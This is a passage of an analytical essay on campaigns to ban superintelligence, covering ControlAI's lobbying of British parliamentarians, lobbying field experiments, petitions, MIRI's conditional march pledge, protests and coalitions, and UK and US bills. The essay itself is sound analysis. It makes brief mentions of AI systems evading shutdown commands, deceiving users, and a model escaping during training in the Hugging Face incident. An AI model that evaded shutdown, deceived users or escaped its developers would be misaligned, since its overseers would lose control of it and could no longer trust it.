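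They chose the eight for variety in method, size and political setting, and all eight were well known and relatively successful. Two didn't seek parliamentarians' endorsements. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected pledges from local councillors, and Greenpeace from voters. The Conservative Environment Network and the anti-poverty charity Results UK each recruited about nine parliamentarians a year over long periods. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group, made up of Conservative MPs opposed to climate targets, gathered about 17 a year.

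That leaves three serious rivals. The People's Pledge campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on membership of the European Union. Zero Hour has been seeking support for a climate and nature bill since 2020. The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, led to the Climate Change Act. The table shows their rates, calculated from lgonza's totals.

| Campaign | Signatories | Duration | Per year | MPs only, per year | Per year for each full-time parliamentary campaigner |
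|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 35 | 31 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 | 6–12 |

lgonza ranks ControlAI among the fastest of the nine campaigns and among the most efficient for its staff. Both claims hold if every signature counts equally. But the People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only MPs, while nearly two thirds of ControlAI's signatories are peers or members of devolved legislatures. Counting MPs alone, ControlAI is level with Zero Hour and far behind the other two. The lead in efficiency over Zero Hour is also doubtful, because it depends on whether Zero Hour had one person working on Parliament or two.

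lgonza would answer that ControlAI had a harder job. It started without insiders, celebrities or an established organisation, on a subject few parliamentarians had heard of. The People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. This is a fair point, and it makes the totals more impressive than the ranking does. But ControlAI wasn't starting from nothing. It had the 2023 statement, with its Nobel laureates and chief executives, to put on the table at every meeting, and within weeks it had the YouGov poll as well.

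The campaigns also asked for different things. Most of the Big Ask's 412 MPs only had to sign an early day motion, a formal proposal that the Commons almost never debates. Joining the Conservative Environment Network means accepting some broad principles. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as more demanding than either.

Because lgonza looked only at campaigns that had done fairly well, the comparison can't show how often campaigns like ControlAI's fail. It also can't show how much of the success came from the method rather than the people using it, or how many signatories would have spoken up anyway as AI became bigger news. lgonza acknowledges these last two limits, and that recruiting parliamentarians isn't the same as changing policy. The two campaigns in the comparison that changed the law or the constitution had large public followings as well as support in Parliament. Friends of the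 Earth, for example, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs.

### Field experiments on lobbying

Political scientists have run field experiments on professional lobbying in the United States. These experiments address the problem of who agrees to meet, but none concerned AI.

The first obstacle for advocates is getting a meeting. In a 2016 study, Kalla and Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The group told randomly chosen offices that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior people, such as the member of Congress or the chief of staff, attended three to four times as often when the office expected donors.

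A small nonprofit with no money to give to candidates should therefore expect to meet junior staff, and ControlAI's American figures fit this. British backbenchers, the members who hold no government post, seem easier to reach, but ministers are not. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings on AI policy between British ministers and the industry or its allies from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office, but most of the people it meets can't set policy.

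The evidence is mixed on whether briefing legislators changes what they do. In an experiment Adam Zelizer published in 2018, members of an American state legislature received briefings on randomly chosen pending bills. They were more likely to cosponsor a bill, which means publicly adding their name to it, if they had been briefed on it. In a 2019 paper, he found that legislators also became more likely to cosponsor when a colleague who shared their office had been briefed. These results are the best experimental support for ControlAI's method, because cosponsoring a bill is quite like signing a statement and because the effect spread between legislators, as Miotti says it does.

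Zelizer also co-wrote *The Limits of Lobbying* with Camp and Schwam-Baird. The paper reports four field experiments in two state legislatures, in which lobbyists contacted a random selection of legislators about particular bills. The lobbying had no detectable effect on what the legislators did in any of the experiments.

Null results like these don't prove that lobbying is useless, because legislatures are small. In a chamber of 150 members where lobbyists approach half and a fifth would support the bill anyway, chance could easily produce a ten-point gap in support between the two halves. A single experiment would probably miss a real effect of seven points, which is about the share of British parliamentarians who have signed ControlAI's statement. Four null results in a row are harder to attribute to small samples, though, and they give good reason to doubt that briefings routinely change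 minds.

The studies' findings may differ because information matters most when legislators have little of it. A lobbyist discussing an ordinary bill may be repeating what party leaders and rival groups have already said, whereas most of the people García Martínez met had heard nothing about superintelligence. If so, campaigners' advantage will shrink as the subject becomes familiar and AI companies start briefing the same backbenchers.

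Alternatively, lobbyists may mainly help legislators who already agree with them. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying is more like a subsidy than persuasion, because lobbyists give these allies research and drafting they have no time to do themselves. García Martínez's description of Westminster fits this well. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. For an MP who is already worried about AI, a finished amendment may be more useful than another argument. If so, the briefings mostly matter because they help campaigners find the few legislators who will act.

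ControlAI could test its method the next time it enters a country. It could randomly split the legislators into two halves, contact the first immediately and the second a year later, and count how many in each half raised superintelligence in debates during that year. Signatures wouldn't work as the measure, because only the first half would have had a chance to sign. With 300 legislators in each half, a difference of 20 to 5 would be unlikely to happen by chance. If anything, the test would understate the effect, because legislators in the first half would talk to colleagues in the second.

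### What a signature commits a legislator to

ControlAI's British statement notes that scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It says that specialised AI is beneficial but superintelligence "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain can manage the risks by keeping its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

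The statement doesn't mention a ban, a pause or a treaty. Its sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, so a signatory who thinks the danger is remote can still agree with it. The commitment to binding regulation comes from Labour's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to keep a promise the party made to voters. lgonza classes the request as demanding, and the line about superintelligence and national security does go further than most politicians had before. Still, the 125 names are better evidence of concern about superintelligence than of support for the prohibition ControlAI wants.

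*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back Sobel's bill, and that the government refused. That is about three quarters as many as the 93 Westminster signatories ControlAI had in May. The letter suggests that many of those who signed the mild statement would also accept the strong one, although the two lists may not overlap much and AI was constantly in the news that month.

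Fewer people do things that take more effort than signing a statement. lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk that came out of the briefings, or about one for every six signatories. Eleven MPs, some of whom had signed the statement, co-sponsored an amendment on emergency powers to shut down AI systems. Every campaign loses people at each step, and the first few to act can matter more than the next hundred to sign. But these numbers give a better idea than the signature count of how many parliamentarians would spend time on the issue.

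A signature doesn't bind anyone to vote a certain way, and it lapses when the signatory leaves Parliament. The Conservative Environment Network had 49 MPs after the 2024 election, down from a peak of over 130. ControlAI's list is less vulnerable to one party's collapse because its signatories come from several parties and include peers, who don't face elections.

Supporters can also have to stop speaking out when they become ministers, because British ministers have to defend the government's position in public, whatever they signed as backbenchers. ControlAI's best-known supporters include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, who both signed after leaving office.

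## Letters, petitions, marches and protests

Citizens have less access to legislators than ControlAI's advisers do, but they have votes. They can show that they care about superintelligence by writing letters, signing petitions, marching or blocking entrances. Officials judge how strongly citizens feel by the effort citizens make.

### Letters and calls

ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. According to lgonza, the British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails to politicians by May 2026, and these emails alone won an estimated five to ten of ControlAI's 125 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If an email takes one to three minutes, as ControlAI tells its supporters, each signature took them between 17 and 100 hours. ControlAI's parliamentary staff each won about 31 signatures a year, or one for every 55 hours of work,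 so the two methods take similar amounts of time, though the supporters are unpaid.

The estimate could be too low. García Martínez thinks the emails also made MPs pay more attention to superintelligence. If so, some may have accepted a briefing because of the emails, and ControlAI would then credit their signatures to the briefing. The estimate could also be too high, since an MP who signed after hearing from constituents might have signed anyway because a colleague had. ControlAI could measure the emails' effect by asking subscribers in a random half of Britain's constituencies to write now and the rest to write in three months.

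The totals are much larger when American messages are included. In 2025, over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used ControlAI's tools to send more than 160,000 messages, or about five each. By June 2026, ControlAI's page about its American work listed over 195,000 messages, though this may include British ones. ControlAI gives no estimate of how many American legislators the messages persuaded.

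The best evidence that constituents' messages work comes from two field experiments by Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University. He studied coalitions that got citizens to contact state legislators about a bill (MSUToday, 2023), and compared randomly chosen legislators who were contacted with others who weren't. In the New Hampshire experiment, published in 2009, an average of three emails raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points, according to the summary in *Writing Your Representatives*. In Michigan, where Bergan and Rick Cole tested phone calls, the increase was about 12 points. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, adds that the effect didn't depend on the legislator's party or how competitive the district was.

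A campaign for an AI treaty should probably expect less. Members of New Hampshire's 400-seat House each represent about 3,300 people, so three emails to one of them are equivalent, per constituent, to about 90 to a British MP or 700 to a member of the US House. ControlAI's supporters have sent about 15 per MP and, if all 195,000 messages went to Congress, about 360 per member. The request is also harder to agree to, because a state legislator can easily say yes to a bill about to come to a vote, whereas nobody has yet negotiated the treaty a senator would have to support.

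Other experiments suggest that legislators respond to information about their voters. In a 2011 study, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave randomly chosen members of New Mexico's House a poll of their constituents on a spending proposal. Those members became much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The four null results in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) are consistent with this, because they concern professional lobbyists, who can't speak for a district.

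However, emails may be becoming less informative to legislators. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that a campaign can now produce 10,000 emails for about the price of 100, so a full inbox no longer shows that voters care. Legislators receive so many form letters that their staff have needed new ways to process them. Because ControlAI's tool makes emails quick to write, it probably increases the number sent but reduces the influence of each one.

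Calls and visits take more effort than email, and Bergan's 2009 paper suggested that they might also work better, in a passage reproduced in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009). His Michigan calls had a smaller effect than his New Hampshire emails, but the states and bills were different, so the comparison is weak. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, also recommends personal contact that takes effort. He adds that politicians are particularly afraid of being blamed for a disaster they were warned about, and a letter puts the warning on record. PauseAI's American branch organised a conference, *PauseCon US*, in Washington in April 2026, where volunteers were to learn how to lobby and then visit the staff of their own members of Congress.

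### Petitions and open letters

Signing a petition takes less effort than writing an email, so a petition's influence depends mostly on who signs it and how many people do. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a conditional ban in one sentence. Besides Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry, the signatories included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people signed within a few months.

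Rice and Bannon agree on very little, but both could sign the statement because it was short and didn't require them to agree on why superintelligence should be illegal or who should enforce the ban.

No leading AI company stopped its work because of the statement. Eleven months later, Sanders and Casar proposed a ban in Congress, and more than 70 British parliamentarians asked their prime minister for one. The statement may have helped by showing politicians that respectable people held this view, but the warnings from inside the companies had also become much louder by then. More than 30,000 people signed the Institute's earlier letter, from March 2023, which called for a six-month pause. No laboratory paused, and one signatory, Elon Musk, founded a new AI company that year. But Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November.

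Some petitions have an official effect. The British government responds to any petition on Parliament's website that gets 10,000 signatures, and MPs consider a debate if it gets 100,000. American petitions mostly help organisers find people they can ask to do more. Food & Water Watch's petition *Congress* collects names in support of the Sanders and Casar bill.

Few people who sign something go on to do more. In Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote, which lgonza compared with ControlAI's campaign, 223,737 British voters made a pledge, but supporters sent 10,315 emails to candidates, fewer than one for every twenty pledges.

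### A march that needs 100,000 names

MIRI's supporters can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it. The organisers will then set a date, normally with at least a month's notice. Otherwise, they will put their effort into something else. They set this threshold because a large march can be very powerful but a small one "can send the wrong message", according to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the book's website.

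Economists call a conditional pledge like this an assurance contract, and the fundraising site Kickstarter works the same way. Suppose 100,000 people would travel to Washington if they knew the others were coming, but none of them wants to stand there with only 500. If the organisers just announce a date, most people will stay at home because they can't be sure the others will come. With a conditional pledge, each person can safely commit, because nobody has to march unless all 100,000 sign up.

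By 31 May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the 100,000 target, and another 1,896 had signed up for notifications. The number of pledges is probably higher now, because the warnings in September brought many people into the campaigns. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported that tens of thousands had signed up with PauseAI's British branch within days.

The condition removes the fear of a small crowd, but people have other reasons not to sign. They can't know whether they will be free on an unknown date. The page says that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. Someone who puts the chance at 10% might want a treaty just as much but not want to march in support of that claim. Many of the people who worry most about AI also live around San Francisco or London and would have to travel.

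The public counter may also discourage people from signing. A visitor who sees 1,056 names can reasonably conclude that the march will never happen and that signing is pointless, so the next visitor sees almost the same number. Scott Hale, Helen Margetts and Taha Yasseri tracked more than 8,000 petitions on the Downing Street website and found that most successful ones grew quickly, and that first-day signatures helped to predict the final total. A pledge that has reached 1% of its target after several months would need something like a serious accident or a celebrity's endorsement to start growing again.

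The Free State Project is a rare example of a large conditional pledge that reached its target. In 2001 it began asking libertarians to promise to move to the same small state once 20,000 had agreed, and in 2003 its members chose New Hampshire. The pledge reached 20,000 signers in 2016, but five years later fewer than half had moved. Marching for a day is much easier than moving house, but if half of MIRI's 100,000 pledgers stayed away, 50,000 people would march.

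Sympathisers have suggested starting with a march of 10,000 people in San Francisco, which might build momentum. The argument against this is that one that size might take almost as much work to organise as a march of 100,000, and famous supporters may be willing to help only once. Leaving the pledge open until more people want to march takes MIRI almost no effort.

### Whether protests change minds and votes

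Some evidence supports MIRI's view that size matters. In 2017 Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave published an experiment in which Belgian politicians watched television news reports about a demonstration. The researchers altered the reports to vary the number of protesters and how united, respectable and committed they seemed. Politicians' views of the issue changed most when the crowd was large and when the protesters were united.

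The best-known study of protest and voting concerns the Tea Party, the American conservative movement that held rallies in hundreds of places on 15 April 2009. Bigger rallies tend to happen where a movement is already popular, so simply comparing places with large and small rallies would exaggerate the effect of protest. Andreas Madestam and colleagues instead compared places where it rained that day with places that stayed dry. Rain reduced attendance, and it was unrelated to local politics after adjusting for how often it rains in each place in April. Places that stayed dry had a stronger movement afterwards and gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 elections, an estimated seven to fourteen for each extra protester. Their members of Congress also voted more conservatively.

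The estimate is less certain than the number of places suggests, since neighbouring counties tend to get the same rain. The Tea Party also had enthusiastic coverage from Fox News and a party that its supporters could vote for. But the study shows that a protest can change politics as well as reveal what people already think. Omar Wasow's research on the American civil rights movement supports the same conclusion. Counties near nonviolent protests moved slightly towards the Democrats, while violent protests in 1968 probably drove white voters to the Republicans.

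AI protests are growing but still small. PauseAI's British branch began in 2023 with two people outside Google DeepMind's office in London. On 21 November 2026, about 1,000 people joined what PauseAI called its largest rally so far, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). If each of them had the same effect as a protester at a Tea Party rally, the march would move 7,000 to 14,000 votes, an average of 11 to 22 in each of Britain's 650 constituencies.

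On 20 October, people in 50 US cities and on college campuses walked out to "freeze" AI. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, where one might expect the most interest.

There isn't much evidence for MIRI's fear that small protests do harm. They can attract ridicule. A September post on a conservative blog, Eastman's *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026), mocks demonstrations in San Francisco, Poland and Bellevue, Washington, in its title and puts the word "protests" in quotation marks in its summary. But a hostile writer could have mocked a larger march too, and PauseAI could hardly have reached 1,000 people without first holding small protests.

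### Lawful protest and civil disobedience

PauseAI keeps its protests legal, which helps it work with politicians. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a film screening in Parliament in October 2025 and a debate two months later, which the group proposed and helped to organise. PauseAI sent every MP a memo before the debate and drafted some of the speeches.

Stop AI, a San Francisco group that wants a permanent ban on AGI, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of its members. Civil disobedience can get a few people into the news when a lawful protest of the same size would go unreported. Risking jail also shows that the protesters are sincere. But arrests can make it harder to work with legislators, since few MPs would read out a speech drafted by people awaiting trial.

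Extreme groups can also affect their moderate allies, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. The moderates may gain because they seem reasonable by comparison, or lose because the public blames the whole movement. Herbert Haines, who studied the effect in the 1980s, found that outside donors gave more to moderate civil rights organisations as Black radicals became more prominent.

In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in two experiments with 2,772 people, who read about moderate and radical factions of the animal rights and climate movements. Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used extreme tactics, but not when they merely had more extreme aims. This is evidence against some campaigners' hope that demanding a ban on superintelligence will make safety tests look moderate, though people who hear a demand for years may respond differently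 from people who read one description.

Some evidence comes from real protests too. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive. The study had no control group, so something else in the news could have caused such a small rise.

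The radicals themselves tend to lose support. In several experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property made people less sympathetic to the movement that used them. Moderates are therefore more likely to benefit if the public can tell them apart from the radicals. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades, but few people have heard of PauseAI or Stop AI. Their names are also easy to confuse, so a blockade by one could easily reduce support for the other.

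### Allies and what they want

Few people would march over the risk of extinction alone, so some campaigners want to join forces with groups that oppose AI for other reasons. Unions and churches already have the members, meeting places and experienced organisers that AI safety groups lack. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, says that grassroots advocacy is arguably the most underfunded area of AI safety, given how urgent and promising it is. Gates is not a neutral judge, having founded a grassroots group called Humans in Control.

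The October walkout was an attempt at this kind of alliance. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions founded its organiser, Irreplaceable, which launched in August. The partners listed on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include a nurses' union, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, and the AI safety groups Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race. Irreplaceable quotes AI researchers who fear human extinction, and also complains about lost jobs, stolen work, surveillance and damage to the climate.

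Other groups focus on one of these complaints. Climate activists behind the *Unplug AI Week of Action* in New York in September wanted governments to halt data centre construction, which they blamed for higher energy bills, depleted water supplies and new demand for fossil fuels. Parents who wanted families and teachers to decide how schools use AI planned rallies at Google's offices on 11 November, according to Four Norms' *No Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools Protest, November 11*. Some religious leaders are closer to MIRI's position. In May 2025 two American evangelical leaders, Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore, wrote to President Trump supporting useful AI tools but opposing smarter-than-human machines that nobody could control.

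| Ally | What it wants | What MIRI's draft treaty would give it |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents of data centres | A halt to construction | Less demand for new training sites, but data centres could go on running existing models |
| Parents' groups | A say over AI in classrooms | Nothing directly |
| Unions | Protection for jobs and working conditions | Protection from future systems only |
| Evangelical leaders | Useful tools without uncontrollable machines | Most of it |

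Most of these allies would therefore gain little from a treaty and would expect help with their own demands in return. ControlAI has decided that this exchange isn't worthwhile, at least for data centres. It refuses to back a moratorium on building them, which keeps its message clear but turns away the people who won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. A campaigner could reasonably support a moratorium to slow AI down, though local bans may only move the construction elsewhere.

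Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. The coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and part of its work is designing better AI systems, so some members may have more interest in building AI than in stopping it.

Allies can also narrow a campaign's political appeal. Irreplaceable's partners are mostly progressive, and one, Schools Drop ICE, opposes immigration enforcement. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, and a Republican senator who might have agreed with Bannon about superintelligence would find it hard to appear beside these groups.

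Politicians in the Belgian experiment responded to unity as well as numbers, which suggests a further difficulty for protests that combine different complaints. Extinction Rebellion and a newer group, Pull The Plug, led hundreds of people to Downing Street on 5 December with placards that read "Stop AI before it stops us". Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists complaints including misinformation, copyright, surveillance and the environment, but not extinction. A minister who wanted to satisfy the marchers could offer rules on data centres without regulating superintelligence.

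A precise demand can unite protesters with different views. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes a July 2026 march in San Francisco where protesters asked the head of every major laboratory to promise a pause if all the others credibly did the same. Sloan says he wouldn't have joined a march against AI in general, but he admired the elegance of this demand. The proposed promise works like MIRI's pledge, except that companies make it.

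The Big Ask, a British climate campaign launched in 2005, brought together more than 100 organisations to campaign for a single climate law. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch. "Freeze AI" is also a short demand, but a nurse may think it refers to the software in her hospital, while a climate activist may think it refers to the data centre down the road. Coalition partners will have to agree on what a freeze would stop before they can ask a senator to vote for one.

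## From declared support to laws and treaties

Within about two weeks of each other in September 2026, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Neither has become law. Both bills would also require their governments to seek an international ban, which would be harder to achieve than passing either bill.

### Debates in the House of Lords

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. On 8 January, a peer asked the government to recognise it as an extinction threat, stop anyone from building it in Britain and champion an international agreement to ban it, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the parliamentary record. On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who thanked ControlAI for its support, asked for an international moratorium.

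Ten peers spoke in the second debate before the minister replied. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, five wanted a moratorium or a prohibition, and five opposed one or doubted that it would work. Most of the doubters accepted the danger, apparently persuaded by campaigners, but not the proposed remedy. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko, who had talked to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute, considered it unenforceable. Lord Markham, also a Conservative, agreed that superintelligence was dangerous but was more afraid that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build it first.

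The minister, Baroness Lloyd, said that existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use, and declined to speculate about new laws. She argued that Britain would be safest if it stayed competitive in AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had already objected to this approach, arguing that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. Three days earlier, the government had said in reply to an oral question that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable.

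Some peers preferred Baroness Harding's idea of a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. She modelled it on Mary Warnock's committee on embryo research, which proposed in 1984 that scientists stop experiments on human embryos after 14 days. At the time, Harding said, scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. This is a good example of a limit that came before the technology, but Parliament took six years to put it into law, and no country thought that a rival's embryo research threatened its security.

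### Alex Sobel's bill

An MP outside the government can try to change the law by amending a government bill or by introducing a new one. Alex Sobel did both. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have let a minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* adds that the amendment could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. Amending a government bill helps because the government wants the rest of the bill to pass, but Sobel's amendment wouldn't have stopped anyone from building AI systems.

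UK Parliament (2026) lists Sobel's bill on 8 September as a Ten Minute Rule motion, a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Its purpose, as stated in the draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is to prevent the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Pinsent Masons explains that the bill would also restrict work on precursors to superintelligence, punish offenders with large fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. The bill defines superintelligence by its capacity to make human authorities ineffective and so damage national security. A system that could hack the police, the army and the power grid at once might meet that definition without being better than people at everything.

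The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were still "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind. Stan notes that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries for an international agreement.

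The second reading, when MPs first debate what a bill would do, was set for 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for that day, and Sobel's isn't among them. It gives no reason. Sponsors often move a bill to a later date if MPs are unlikely to reach it.

The bill would probably have made no progress that day anyway. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and normally leaves private members' bills 13 Fridays a session, with five hours of debate each Friday. MPs usually spend those hours on the first one or two bills. The 20 MPs who win an annual ballot have priority, and often only their bills have a chance to advance, as Parallel Parliament explains. On 13 November, the Conservative MP for Christchurch alone had 13 of the 22 bills on the list.

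If MPs haven't reached a bill by half past two on a Friday, it can go forward only if nobody objects, and a single objection postpones it to another Friday. Parallel Parliament (2025) records that this happened to one bill after another on 4 July 2025, including one about safety in multi-storey car parks. A bill with the same title was twentieth on the list for 13 November 2026. Bills also fail if they haven't passed when a session of Parliament ends. Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords* reports that Lord Holmes introduced an AI bill in late 2023, lost it when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and had to start again.

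Private members' bills sometimes become major laws. Britain abolished hanging for murder in 1965 and legalised abortion in 1967 through such bills, but in both cases the government gave MPs the time they needed. A failed bill can also serve as a model for the government's own legislation. The bill that Friends of the Earth promoted in its Big Ask campaign never became law, but the government passed its own Climate Change Act in 2008. Sobel seems to hope for something similar, since he wrote that his bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats".

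The government has moved a little. Burnham has called Britain "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation on AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reports that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to lead the first debate on the subject in the main Commons chamber on 19 November. He planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", but such a debate can't compel ministers to act. When peers asked about AI legislation in July, the government pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill", as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October the government wanted to lead the world on AI safety but couldn't agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

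### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.

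According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading a shutdown command. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban, although that would be too late if MIRI is right. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves the company, and individuals would also face penalties.

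The bill may cover more than its title suggests, because it also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. One objection is that this would outlaw AI that millions of people already use, since current models sometimes deceive users. It could also outlaw poker programs, because they bluff.

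Casar replies that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and says he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The department could also let a company keep its model in use if the company removed the forbidden ability under supervision, and it could set rules for how much deception is too much. Removal might work for weapons design, because a developer can leave the relevant science out of a model's training. It is much less likely to work for deception, which nobody knows how to remove reliably. The sponsors may have to narrow the definition or admit that the law would take some existing products off the market.

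MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem by limiting computing power, which inspectors can measure. But the computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. A definition based on abilities wouldn't go out of date as algorithms improve, but inspectors would find it harder to apply.

The bill has little chance of passing soon, despite the Democrats' victory in November. In the week Sanders and Casar unveiled it, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. If it passed, Trump could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override him.

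Some likely allies also held back. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill's compulsory American pause wouldn't wait for an international agreement, and Casar said others objected to that.

### Three regulatory proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three other major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

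| Proposal | Who put it forward | What sets it apart | Main weakness for someone worried about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Leaves the most freedom to developers | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Approval may come after the dangerous model exists |
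| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

Campaigners who fear extinction care a great deal about when the government checks a model. Approval before release protects the public from a dangerous product, but a model could also escape while its developer is training or testing it, as one did in the Hugging Face incident. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing that risk, because its evaluators would already be inside the company and the government could require slower progress. That is still far from a halt, and 18 months is a long wait for anyone who thinks, as Jacob Coxon does, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

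These proposals could still make a treaty easier to reach. A government with its own evaluators inside the leading companies could prove to another country that it was keeping a promise. Without those evaluators, it would have to build that capacity after signing. Campaigners who oppose the proposals as too weak might therefore delay something a treaty would need.

### International declarations

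On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). He can't require any country to meet that deadline. A framework for managing risks might also allow companies to build superintelligence as long as they followed certain procedures.

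Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The alerts could help governments learn of accidents sooner, but a company could keep every promise in the Paris Call and go on trying to build superintelligence.

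A binding international agreement on AI already exists. The Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security. Governments can evidently agree on AI rules that exempt their most sensitive projects, but a ban on superintelligence couldn't include such an exemption.

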